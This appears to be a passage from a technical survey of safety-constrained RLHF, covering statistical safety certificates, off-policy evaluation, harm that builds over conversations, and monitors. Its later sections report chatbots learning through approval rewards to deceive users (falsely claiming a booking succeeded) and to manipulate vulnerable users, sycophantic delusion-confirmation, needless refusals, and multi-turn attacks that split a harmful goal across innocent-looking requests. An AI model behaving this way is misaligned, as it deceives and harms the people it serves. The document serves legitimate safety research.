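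The experiment did not test the certificate, because it used a version of the algorithm that does not certify its result. For each prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, the program only shifted probability between the two recorded replies. It raised the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 while keeping helpfulness almost exactly at the required minimum on the training prompts and slightly above it on the test prompts. Both scores are the program's own estimates.

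Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not apply to individual prompts, individual replies or a changed mix of prompts. The theorem bounds only the average cost over a fixed set of prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of prompts are ordinary questions with an average cost of 0.05, and 10 per cent are about self-harm, with an average cost of 0.5. The overall average is 0.095, which meets a limit of 0.1 even though the average for self-harm prompts is five times that limit. If the share of self-harm prompts rises to 20 per cent after release, the overall average becomes 0.14, and the same chatbot exceeds the limit.

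### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

A developer can avoid many of these assumptions by testing the finished model on prompts that played no part in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into their algorithm, High-Confidence Safe RLHF. It belongs to the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The user of a Seldonian algorithm defines unsafe behaviour and chooses a probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

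Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures how unsafe the result is, and a value above zero counts as a failure. In High-Confidence Safe RLHF, g is the average cost minus the limit. The algorithm has three stages:

1. The program divides the prompts into a training set and a smaller safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, so that the candidate is likely to pass the later test.
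3. The candidate replies to the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the replies. The program calculates an upper confidence bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate, and otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation/√m

Here m is the number of test replies, and t depends on the confidence level. Suppose 400 replies have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is zero. At 95 per cent confidence, t is 1.65, so the upper bound is −0.3 + 1.65 × 4/20, or 0.03. The candidate fails, although its measured average is below the limit. If 1,600 replies gave the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be −0.14 and the candidate would pass. It would also pass with 400 replies if the developer accepted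 90 per cent confidence, since t would fall to 1.28 and the bound to −0.04.

A chatbot can pass this test even if many of its replies are harmful. If the costs in this example follow a normal distribution, 47 per cent of the replies have a cost above zero. Greater confidence in the average does not remove this weakness, which also appeared in the three-reply example with λ.

The pessimistic limit in the training stage is much stricter. It requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay within the limit, where:

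K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√m

B is the number of replies in each training batch, and t and t′ are the values from the t-test for B and m replies. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin is needed because training produces many versions of the model, and some will look safe on the training prompts by luck. With batches of 64, 400 test replies and 95 per cent confidence, K is about 1. If the standard deviation is still 4, the average cost has to fall to about −4, and only 16 per cent of normally distributed costs would then be above zero. In this example, the pessimistic training limit reduces harmful replies far more than the test.

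Very safe replies increase the standard deviation just as very harmful ones do, so limiting it can penalize a reply for becoming safer. With K = 1, this happens once a reply is more than one standard deviation safer than average. The penalty may discourage blanket refusals if the cost model gives them the lowest costs.

### How often the guarantee failed

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B). To measure the failure rate, they trained the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset.

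Thirty successes are barely enough to support the algorithm's guarantee of a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. If the trials were independent, they rule out a rate above 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. All the candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the safety test. High-Confidence Safe RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while *Safe RLHF* met all but the last two. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment cannot show how often either method would fail.

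The new method did not make the Llama model less useful. GPT-4 compared the Llama model's replies to 100 prompts with those of a *Safe RLHF* model. On helpfulness, the new model won 55 comparisons and lost 30. On harmlessness, it won 46 and lost 29, a result close to what chance could produce.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may not match actual harm. The researchers trained this cost model on comparisons alone, without safe and unsafe labels to set the zero point, so a certified average below zero does not show that the average reply is safe. To address this, a developer could have people label the test replies and apply the same kind of bound to those labels.

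The t-test also assumes that the average of the test costs is roughly normally distributed. This is usually reasonable for large samples, but it can fail when severe harms are rare. If one reply in 10,000 does harm with a cost of 10,000, it adds 1 to the true average, but a test with 400 replies will miss it 96 per cent of the time. As an alternative, Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution as long as the costs have known bounds, but requires a wider margin. For 400 replies with costs between −10 and 10, the average would have to be below −1.22 to pass at 95 per cent confidence, compared with −0.33 in the t-test example.

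The test, like the certificate from recorded pairs, is valid only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to evade detection.

A developer can also undermine the guarantee by testing new models until one passes. If each unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the developer tests ten of them on fresh prompts, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same safety set is no better, because the developer gradually learns what passes on those prompts.

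### Limiting the whole distribution of cost

A chatbot that is always slightly rude can have the same average safety cost as one that is usually polite and occasionally dangerous. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the new chatbot's costs with the reference model's at every level.

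The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance. For any cost, however high or low, the new chatbot should exceed it no more often than the reference model does. Equivalently, if both chatbots' costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new chatbot's cost should be no higher at any position. This is hard to train for directly, so RAD requires a minimum total improvement instead:

average over all positions of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ

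The formula counts only improvements. Suppose each chatbot has four equally common replies, with costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the reference chatbot and −8, −6, −4 and 9 for the new one. The first three positions each improve by 6, so the formula gives 18/4, or 4.5. The new chatbot therefore satisfies a requirement of κ = 4, even though its worst reply is much more harmful, with a cost of 9 instead of 4.

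Chittepu and colleagues state that the formula alone does not certify dominance. They expect deteriorations to approach zero as training converges, but their published comparisons include only the net difference between improvements and deteriorations, which is not enough to confirm this.

Giving more weight to high costs helps. One version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst replies. If it counted the worst quarter in the example, the improvement would be zero and the new chatbot would fail. Other versions increase the weight gradually with cost, so a developer could choose a steeper increase for a medical chatbot than for a general assistant.

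The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, the BeaverTails data and three training runs per version. The researchers required a total improvement of 10 and gave *Safe RLHF* a limit of −10, because the reference model's average cost was about zero. The table shows the share of replies that the cost model classed as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each version less or more harmful than *Safe RLHF* on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The remaining comparisons were ties.

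| Weighting in RAD | Safe replies | Less harmful than *Safe RLHF* | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One chosen position | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst replies only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponentially increasing | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

*Safe RLHF* gave 93 per cent safe replies, so two of these versions did slightly worse by this measure. With equal weights, RAD did no better than a limit on the average cost, which suggests any benefit comes from the extra weight on high costs. The CVaR version reduced the worst costs but had a higher average cost and a lower helpfulness score from the reward model than *Safe RLHF*. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

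The cost model classed only 55 per cent of the starting model's replies as safe. This also matters for High-Confidence Safe RLHF, whose theory counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. A developer who gets that result and goes back to the starting model may release a more harmful model than the candidate that failed.

RAD covers more than the average cost but has no confidence level. A held-out test could add one using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 1,000 independent test replies, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of replies above any given cost is at most 3.9 percentage points higher than the measured share. This bound holds for all costs at once, but a 3.9-point margin is far too wide for harms that should occur less than once in a thousand replies.

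### Why no test can clear every reply

SafeDPO aims for the strictest guarantee, that every reply will be safe, but a small share of replies to test prompts were still harmful.

Testing also cannot prove that this promise holds. If people check 3,000 independent replies and find no harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 is harmful. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could still send 1,000 harmful ones.

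A developer can guarantee that every reply has passed a particular automatic check, such as a cost filter that substitutes a safe reply when the original fails. This is the closest a developer can come to guaranteeing safety, but it covers only the checker's estimates, so harm that the checker does not recognise can still reach users.

### Estimating a new chatbot's performance from old conversations

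In these tests, the new model writes fresh replies to single prompts. Testing whole conversations would also require users to respond, and certificates for several turns raise further problems. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new chatbot's performance from conversations that other chatbots or people had, which is meant to avoid exposing users to the new chatbot.

The basic tool is the importance weight, the probability that the new chatbot would give a recorded reply divided by the probability that the old one would. Suppose the old chatbot gave a risky reply 10 per cent of the time, and harm followed 30 per cent of its risky replies and 1 per cent of its cautious ones. Its overall harm rate was 3.9 per cent. The new chatbot would give the risky reply 40 per cent of the time, so each risky reply in the log gets a weight of 4 and each cautious one a weight of 0.67. The weighted harm rate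 is 12.6 per cent, which is the new chatbot's true rate, calculated without any user having to talk to it.

A conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its turns. Suppose that at every turn the old chatbot chooses reply A one-third of the time and reply B otherwise, while the new chatbot chooses A two-thirds of the time. Each A then has a weight of 2 and each B a weight of 0.5. After 20 turns, a conversation with only A replies has a weight of about a million, while most others have weights far below 1, so a few conversations dominate the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 recorded conversations from the old chatbot are about as informative as 1,300 from the new one for estimating a five-turn harm rate, but only as informative as three for a twenty-turn rate.

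One response is to cap the weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) caps them at 50 when estimating the value of a health coach's choices of tool and reply style. There are far fewer of these choices than possible sentences, and the cap affected at most 0.29 per cent of the weights. The study evaluates one turn at a time and does not claim that its estimates are unbiased over long conversations. A cap can be dangerous when estimating harm, because a harmful reply that should have a weight of 500 counts for only a tenth as much under a cap of 50.

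Weighting the recorded conversations also cannot show what users would do after advice that no recorded agent gave, such as doubling a dose of sleeping pills. To calculate the weights, a developer needs the probability that the old agents would give each recorded reply, which is unknown if the agents were human.

Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, apply similar ideas to recorded rankings of replies. They estimate how well a new model would match people's preferences without a new human study, either by weighting the recorded data or by training a reward model.

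Logs can also mislead when users choose their own model, because the reasons for their choice may affect how they judge its replies. If people in distress prefer the warmer of two chatbots, that chatbot's log may contain more harm even if its replies are just as safe. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines this problem and proves that a small experiment that assigns models at random, together with a program that runs the candidate models on stored prompts, is enough for a valid comparison. The large log then only makes the estimate more precise.

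### ENIGMA and what its correlations mean

ENIGMA, the method in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021), trains a network to estimate directly how much more often the new chatbot would reach each recorded combination of conversation and reply, much as COptiDICE does. It therefore does not need to multiply weights turn by turn or know the old agents' probabilities. It uses a pretrained language model to help recognise similar conversations, and pads short conversations with placeholder turns to a common length.

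For the first test, Jiang and colleagues trained 24 chatbots to sell flight tickets. Twenty people each had five conversations with every chatbot, for a total of 2,400 conversations with scores for task success. ENIGMA estimated each chatbot's score from the conversations of the other 23. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A rival method that trained a simulated customer reached 0.73. Among only the better chatbots, the correlation was 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the rival method.

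The second test used 29 chatbots for casual conversation and ten measures of language quality. The table shows the average correlation over the ten measures.

| Conversations available to ENIGMA | Correlation with human scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All from the other 28 chatbots | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| A random half | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| A random tenth | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| None from similar chatbots | 0.65 | 0.52 |

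Leaving out data from similar chatbots reduced accuracy more than discarding 90 per cent of the data at random. Jiang and colleagues explain that no off-policy method can be accurate when the new chatbot behaves very differently from the recorded ones, because the smallest achievable error grows with the importance weights. For the same reason, they did not use their recordings of human ticket sellers, who almost always succeed and so reveal little about how a chatbot fails. A company whose only logs come from experienced staff would have the same problem when judging the safety of its first chatbot.

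A high correlation also does not show that a chatbot meets a limit, so it is more useful for choosing between candidates than for approving one. If a method underestimates every chatbot's harm rate by 2 percentage points, its estimates correlate perfectly with the true rates, but a chatbot with a true rate of 3 per cent appears to meet a limit of 1 per cent.

ENIGMA's scores measured task success and language quality, so its results are not evidence that it can estimate harm. Harm would probably be harder to estimate, because a log may contain very few harmful conversations and the estimate would depend on the weights given to those few.

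*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance weights to estimate harm, but from newly generated replies. A second model, which produces harmful text more readily, writes the replies, and each is weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the second model's. If the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the second model gives that reply half the time, it will appear about 500 times in 1,000, each with a weight of 0.00002, and the estimate will be about one in 100,000. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not write out their reasoning first. The paper proposes extending the method to several turns in future work.

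## Harm that builds up over a conversation

Most of the limits and tests described so far apply to one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up in small steps, such as through escalating requests, growing dependence or repeated agreement with a false belief.

### How acceptable replies add up

A user who wants something the chatbot would refuse can ask for it in parts. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what makes a particular teenager vulnerable, then asks for an invented friend who would appeal to that teenager, and finally asks how this friend could bring up drugs. A worried parent might ask the first question and a novelist might make the second request, so the user's purpose is clear only from the sequence.

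Dependence can grow without any bad intent. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) describe how a user shows a little attachment, the chatbot accepts it, and the attachment escalates from there. To measure this, they had a language model play four users, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 turns. The simulated users treated the chatbot as a person, grew fond of it, handed decisions over to it, or did all three. When they did all three, six of the eight chatbots reinforced the attachment significantly more than in control conversations without escalation.

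That result comes from one of two language models used as judges. The judges ranked the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, but they reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons because they used the low end of the scale differently. Cost models trained only on comparisons have the same problem.

Repeated agreement affects beliefs in a similar way. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her neighbours are spying on her, and she assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if they are. One agreement raises her estimate to 18 per cent, and five raise it to 78 per cent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become convinced of something false. In that model, preventing the chatbot from inventing facts and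 warning users about its flattery reduced the risk but did not remove it.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of simulated 16-turn conversations with the same distressed user, who held a delusion in only one of each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, while four open models did so in 41 to 61 per cent. Models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some suggested seeking help far less often when the user was deluded. The failures depended on how many of the user's premises a model had already accepted, not on how warmly it responded to feelings, so a cost model that mainly scores tone would miss them. The study's judge was given at most three earlier turns, so it could also have missed slow changes.

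Single-turn tests can also mislead developers about how often a chatbot gives in to users. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave in in 1.99 per cent of single-turn trials and 8.69 per cent of multi-turn trials when users offered no evidence. Citing several fake sources raised the single-turn rate to 3.08 per cent but lowered the multi-turn rate to 5.67 per cent, so a developer could not have predicted one change from the other.

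### A limit on the whole conversation

In the invented conversation below, the cost limit is 0.2 for each reply and 0.5 for the whole conversation. The last column applies a discount factor of 0.8.

| Turn | What the chatbot does | Cost | Total so far | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells a lonely user that it enjoys their talks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Agrees that her friends are tiring | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
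| 3 | Approves when she cancels a dinner to keep chatting | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Decides for her whether to leave her job | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Agrees that she needs nobody else | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Every reply is within its own limit, but the undiscounted total exceeds the conversation limit at the fifth turn. The discounted total stays well below 0.5. Chen and colleagues limit accumulated cost in this discounted form, which works poorly for escalation because the worst replies come last and are discounted most. The same five replies in reverse order would have a discounted total of 0.45.

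A developer could instead limit the average cost per turn. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a limit for conversations that include images. In the example, the average is 0.12, and fifteen harmless replies afterwards would lower it to 0.03 without undoing any harm. For training, Zhu and colleagues replace the limit with a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, so their method does not enforce a threshold.

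A limit on the total cost can be too strict in long conversations. If the cost model gives every ordinary reply a cost of 0.02, a harmless conversation reaches a limit of 0.5 after 25 turns, and the chatbot may then start refusing. Ignoring very small costs would prevent this, but it would also let a manipulator build up harm gradually through replies whose individual costs are small enough to be ignored.

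Adding up costs also fails when each reply has a cost near zero, as in the example about the teenager. The cost model then has to score each reply in the context of the whole conversation, or score the finished conversation as a unit. A cost critic can then pass the final score back to earlier turns. Suppose telling the lonely user "I enjoy our talks" leads to an average total cost of 0.60, while asking about her friends leads to 0.10. The conversation limit would then rule out "I enjoy our talks" at turn one, before anything looks harmful.

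*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) sets a limit on total cost for customer-service conversations, but its costs represent resources and company policy, not harm to the user.

### Spreading a harmful goal over several turns

Guo and colleagues measured how much more harm a model does when a malicious user spreads a goal over several turns. They built their conversations as follows:

1. They took harmful requests from two existing test sets and kept those that needed real help from a language model, aimed at a usable product such as working code, and divided naturally into at least three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the screening and rewrote some requests that failed, and the researchers checked the results.
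2. Claude turned each request into a plan of about four steps, with a description of the user's skills and motives. In 64 per cent of the plans, the chatbot mainly supplied knowledge that the user lacked. The others used it to profile a target or to multiply an attack.
3. Another language model played the user, following the plan but adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply.

The test set contained 132 malicious goals. When the user stated each goal in a single request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 13 of them, Qwen3-4B with one and GPT-5-mini with none. When the user spread the same goals over a conversation, the numbers rose to 114, 56 and 19. These totals cover whole conversations, so they don't show at which turn the models first gave harmful help.

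Having more chances to fail in a conversation explains only part of the increase. If Llama had a 9.8 per cent chance of failing at each of four independent turns, it would fail in about 34 per cent of conversations, but it actually failed in 86 per cent. The harmless-looking early turns evidently made Llama more likely to accept the later requests.

### TRAJSAFE, a monitor for the conversation

Guo and colleagues also trained TRAJSAFE, a small separate model that reads the conversation before each reply and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. It either does nothing or gives the chatbot an instruction, such as to ask why the user wants the information, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

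TRAJSAFE first learned from example conversations and then by reinforcement learning on simulated ones. At each turn, the program tried several interventions and continued the conversation from each. The reward was:

R = ½(1 − h) + ½s

Here h is a harm score between 0 and 1 from an automatic classifier, and s measures whether the monitor intervened about as often as it should. If the user is malicious, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes, 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention. A third intervention raises the reward only if it lowers h by more than 0.3. If the user is harmless, a single intervention in a five-turn conversation lowers the reward by 0.38.

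The table compares TRAJSAFE with GPT-oss-safeguard, a ready-made safety classifier that checked each user message. The last column gives the share of 146 harmless conversations in which the chatbot refused unnecessarily.

| Chatbot | Protection | Harmful conversations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| | TRAJSAFE | 9.8% | 11.6% |
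| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.4% | 21.2% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 14.4% | 62.3% |
| | TRAJSAFE | 0.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 6.1% | 53.4% |
| | TRAJSAFE | 0.8% | 15.1% |

TRAJSAFE reduced harm far more than the classifier did and caused few extra refusals. A separate classifier, not used in training, scored the harm, which makes the result more credible. On conversations built from an unrelated set of harmful tasks, TRAJSAFE cut Llama's harm rate from 73.1 to 15.4 per cent. But all the users were simulated, and real attackers could study the monitor and adapt to it.

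A company could not train TRAJSAFE in this way from its log alone. The reward depends on whether the user was malicious, which a log does not record. The log also cannot show how a user would have answered a probing question that no agent asked.

### Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, make the guess about the user's intent an explicit step. Their method, Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS), leaves the language model frozen and trains only critics. At each turn it works as follows:

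1. The language model writes five guesses about what the user wants, such as "the user wants to extract harmful instructions".
2. A critic estimates the total future reward that would follow from acting on each guess, and the program picks one at random, favouring high scores.
3. The language model writes five candidate replies based on the chosen guess.
4. A second critic estimates how much each word contributes, averages the results for each reply, and the program again picks at random in favour of high scores.

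Like the critics described earlier, the first critic learns by temporal differences, adjusting each estimate using its own estimate for the next turn, here with γ = 0.99. Over many updates, a harmful reply at turn six can lower the value of the guess at turn one that led to it, which can't happen when a method scores each reply separately.

The reward adds one point if the reply is safe and another if it helps a harmless user. A safe, useful answer to a harmless user earns 2 points. A refusal earns 1, and so does a useful but unsafe answer, which a hard limit would exclude. The random choice also lets some low-scoring replies through. If four candidates score 2 and a harmful one scores 1, the program sends the harmful one about 8 per cent of the time.

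Belaire and colleagues prove that, on average, the candidate their selection step picks scores at least as high as one chosen at random. The proof concerns only the critic's scores, so it does not establish a limit on actual harm.

To test DCGS, they turned single prompts from existing datasets into goals for simulated users. These users began with innocent questions and worked towards their goals over several turns. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini, guided by critics built on a much smaller model. The model counted as resisting an attack if it neither gave a harmful reply nor tried to help the attacker.

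| Version | Medical attacks resisted | Harmless medical goals met | General attacks resisted | Harmless general goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| Medium reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| No reasoning, standard DCGS | 58.1% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 98.5% |
| No reasoning, robust DCGS | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

The gains are substantial and reduce usefulness only slightly, but nearly a quarter or more of the attacks still succeeded. DCGS also did not always resist the most attacks. With Zephyr-7B as the frozen model, the robust version of DCGS resisted 62.5 per cent of the medical attacks, while a version of Zephyr trained against attacks resisted 65 per cent. However, that version of Zephyr met only 80 per cent of the harmless medical goals, compared with 95 per cent for DCGS. The simulator judged replies by the same kind of reward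 used to train the critics, which may have favoured DCGS.

The robust version adds a critic that estimates how much better each guess does than the worst of the five. The published formula subtracts 0.8 times this score, which in a one-turn conversation would favour the guess with the lowest reward. Either the formula contains a sign error or the code differs from it, so anyone reusing the method should check.

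Temporal-difference learning can use stored conversations, so it could in principle train such a critic from a log. But as with TRAJSAFE, the log would need labels for users' intentions, and the critic could badly misjudge guesses and replies unlike those in the log.

### What a multi-turn certificate covers

If a chatbot has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe at each turn, whatever has happened before, its chance of staying safe for ten turns is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For 20 turns, the bound is about 36 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) derives a better bound by sorting conversations into groups of similar ones and treating turns that stay within a group separately from riskier turns that move to another.

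In one example, the worst turn is 90 per cent safe, which gives a simple bound of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, for 20 turns. If 17 of the turns stay within a group and are 98 per cent safe, and the other three are 70 per cent safe, the bound rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24 per cent.

For GPT-4o, the calculated lower bound on the chance of staying safe was 55 per cent over five turns and 32 per cent over ten. In simulated attacks that escalated gradually, the model stayed safe in 78 per cent of five-turn trials and 62 per cent of ten-turn trials, so the bounds held but were far too low to justify a release.

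The certificate covers only attackers who change up to a fixed number of characters in a known message (five in the main tests). It does not cover rewording or gradual escalation, although the bounds happened to hold in the escalation trials. It classifies each state of the conversation as safe or unsafe, mainly by looking for refusals and dangerous keywords, and does not add up small harms. It therefore does not cover a lonely user who becomes dependent without typing anything unusual.

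Liu and colleagues also estimated the quantities in the bound from 100 samples per group, but the theorem requires the worst case over every state in a group. The published percentages are better read as estimates of the bound than as proven guarantees for these models.

### When user approval is the reward

The malicious users in these studies try to make a chatbot do harm. A developer who rewards a chatbot for pleasing people can accidentally produce a similar result. Several of the dialogue agents described earlier learned from signs of user satisfaction, and a thumbs-up button supplies the same kind of reward.

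*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The last column of the table lists what a cost limit would have needed to measure to prevent this behaviour.

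| Conversation | What the chatbot learned | What the cost would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit | Encouragement, and what the user did afterwards |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Whether the reply matches the tool's hidden record, and whether it discourages the user without good reason |
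| A user is unsure about a first risky act, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks | Missing warnings, and harm that appears only after a pleasant first experience |
| A user asks about politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | How much the answer changes when the user's opinion changes |

None of these measures can rely on the user's rating, because the traveller rates the conversation before finding out that there is no ticket, and the new smoker rates it before smoking does any damage to their health.

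In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the users who wanted support for harmful habits rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but gave everyone else sound advice. Even if it harmed all the users it encouraged, its overall harm rate would be 2 per cent, well within an average limit of 5 per cent. A developer would need a separate limit for vulnerable users, and would have to identify them in the log to apply it.

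Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in safety data, including PKU-SafeRLHF, until it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The other was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage users from travelling instead. In other tasks it became harmful even though it had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter let through. A company that filters its conversation log before training can expect the same difficulty.

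Training once on an old log carries less of this risk, because it can reinforce only what the earlier agents did. The risk returns if a company repeatedly releases a chatbot, collects ratings and retrains it, since each release is then another round of the experiment.

The experiment used no real users, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried planning over up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The evidence is strong that approval can be a harmful reward, but it does not show how that harm would grow over a long conversation.

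### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with real users after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

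The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

An invented example shows how such weakening can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.1 and 1.0. The frank reply wins on the main signal alone, but if the developer adds approval at half weight, the flattering reply wins by 1.10 to 1.05. A separate limit on sycophancy would still apply after the change, because its Lagrange multiplier would rise.

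That limit would have required a measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI had none among its release checks. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

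In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A cost function for this harm would have to measure whether the chatbot kept agreeing when the facts or the user's interests called for disagreement, and whether the user relied on it more from week to week. If only users rate the conversations, the most harmful ones could score highest. To label them, a developer would need independent raters to read whole conversations, including those users liked best, and would have to link each user's conversations over time.

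## What tests show about harmful replies and needless refusals

A chatbot that meets its harm limit during training may still give harmful replies to unfamiliar questions. It may also have met the limit by refusing questions it should answer. Researchers test for both faults, but their results depend heavily on who or what judges the replies.

### How much the judge matters

Du and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Chittepu and colleagues (in their work on Lagrangian Reward Augmentation) all scored replies with cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project and used training data from the same group. If that group's labels consistently miss some kind of harm, a chatbot can learn to cause that harm and the test will still count its replies as safe.

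*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports how much judges can differ when scoring chatbot replies. The researchers tested their own chatbot and the *Safe RLHF* chatbot on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. A reply is correct if it answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one. The table shows how many replies each judge counted as correct.

| Judge | *Safe RLHF* chatbot, harmless prompts | *Safe RLHF* chatbot, harmful prompts | New chatbot, harmless prompts | New chatbot, harmful prompts |
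|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 221 | 179 | 225 | 191 |
| New cost model | 225 | 187 | 241 | 193 |
| *Safe RLHF* cost model | 18 | 14 | 86 | 51 |

The experts rate the new chatbot slightly better, with 416 correct replies against the other's 400. The *Safe RLHF* cost model classifies most replies from both chatbots as wrong, but it classifies the new chatbot's replies as correct more than four times as often as the other's. The new cost model's results are much closer to the experts' ratings, though it classifies somewhat too many replies as correct.

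Independent classifiers can disagree too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to handle harmful requests in several ways, then applied three automatic measures to its replies to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. Their own method, NEST, trains the model to explain why a request is harmful instead of giving a stock refusal.

| Version | Unsafe according to Llama-Guard | StrongREJECT harm score | Replies with usable harmful detail |
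|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Stock refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
| NEST | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

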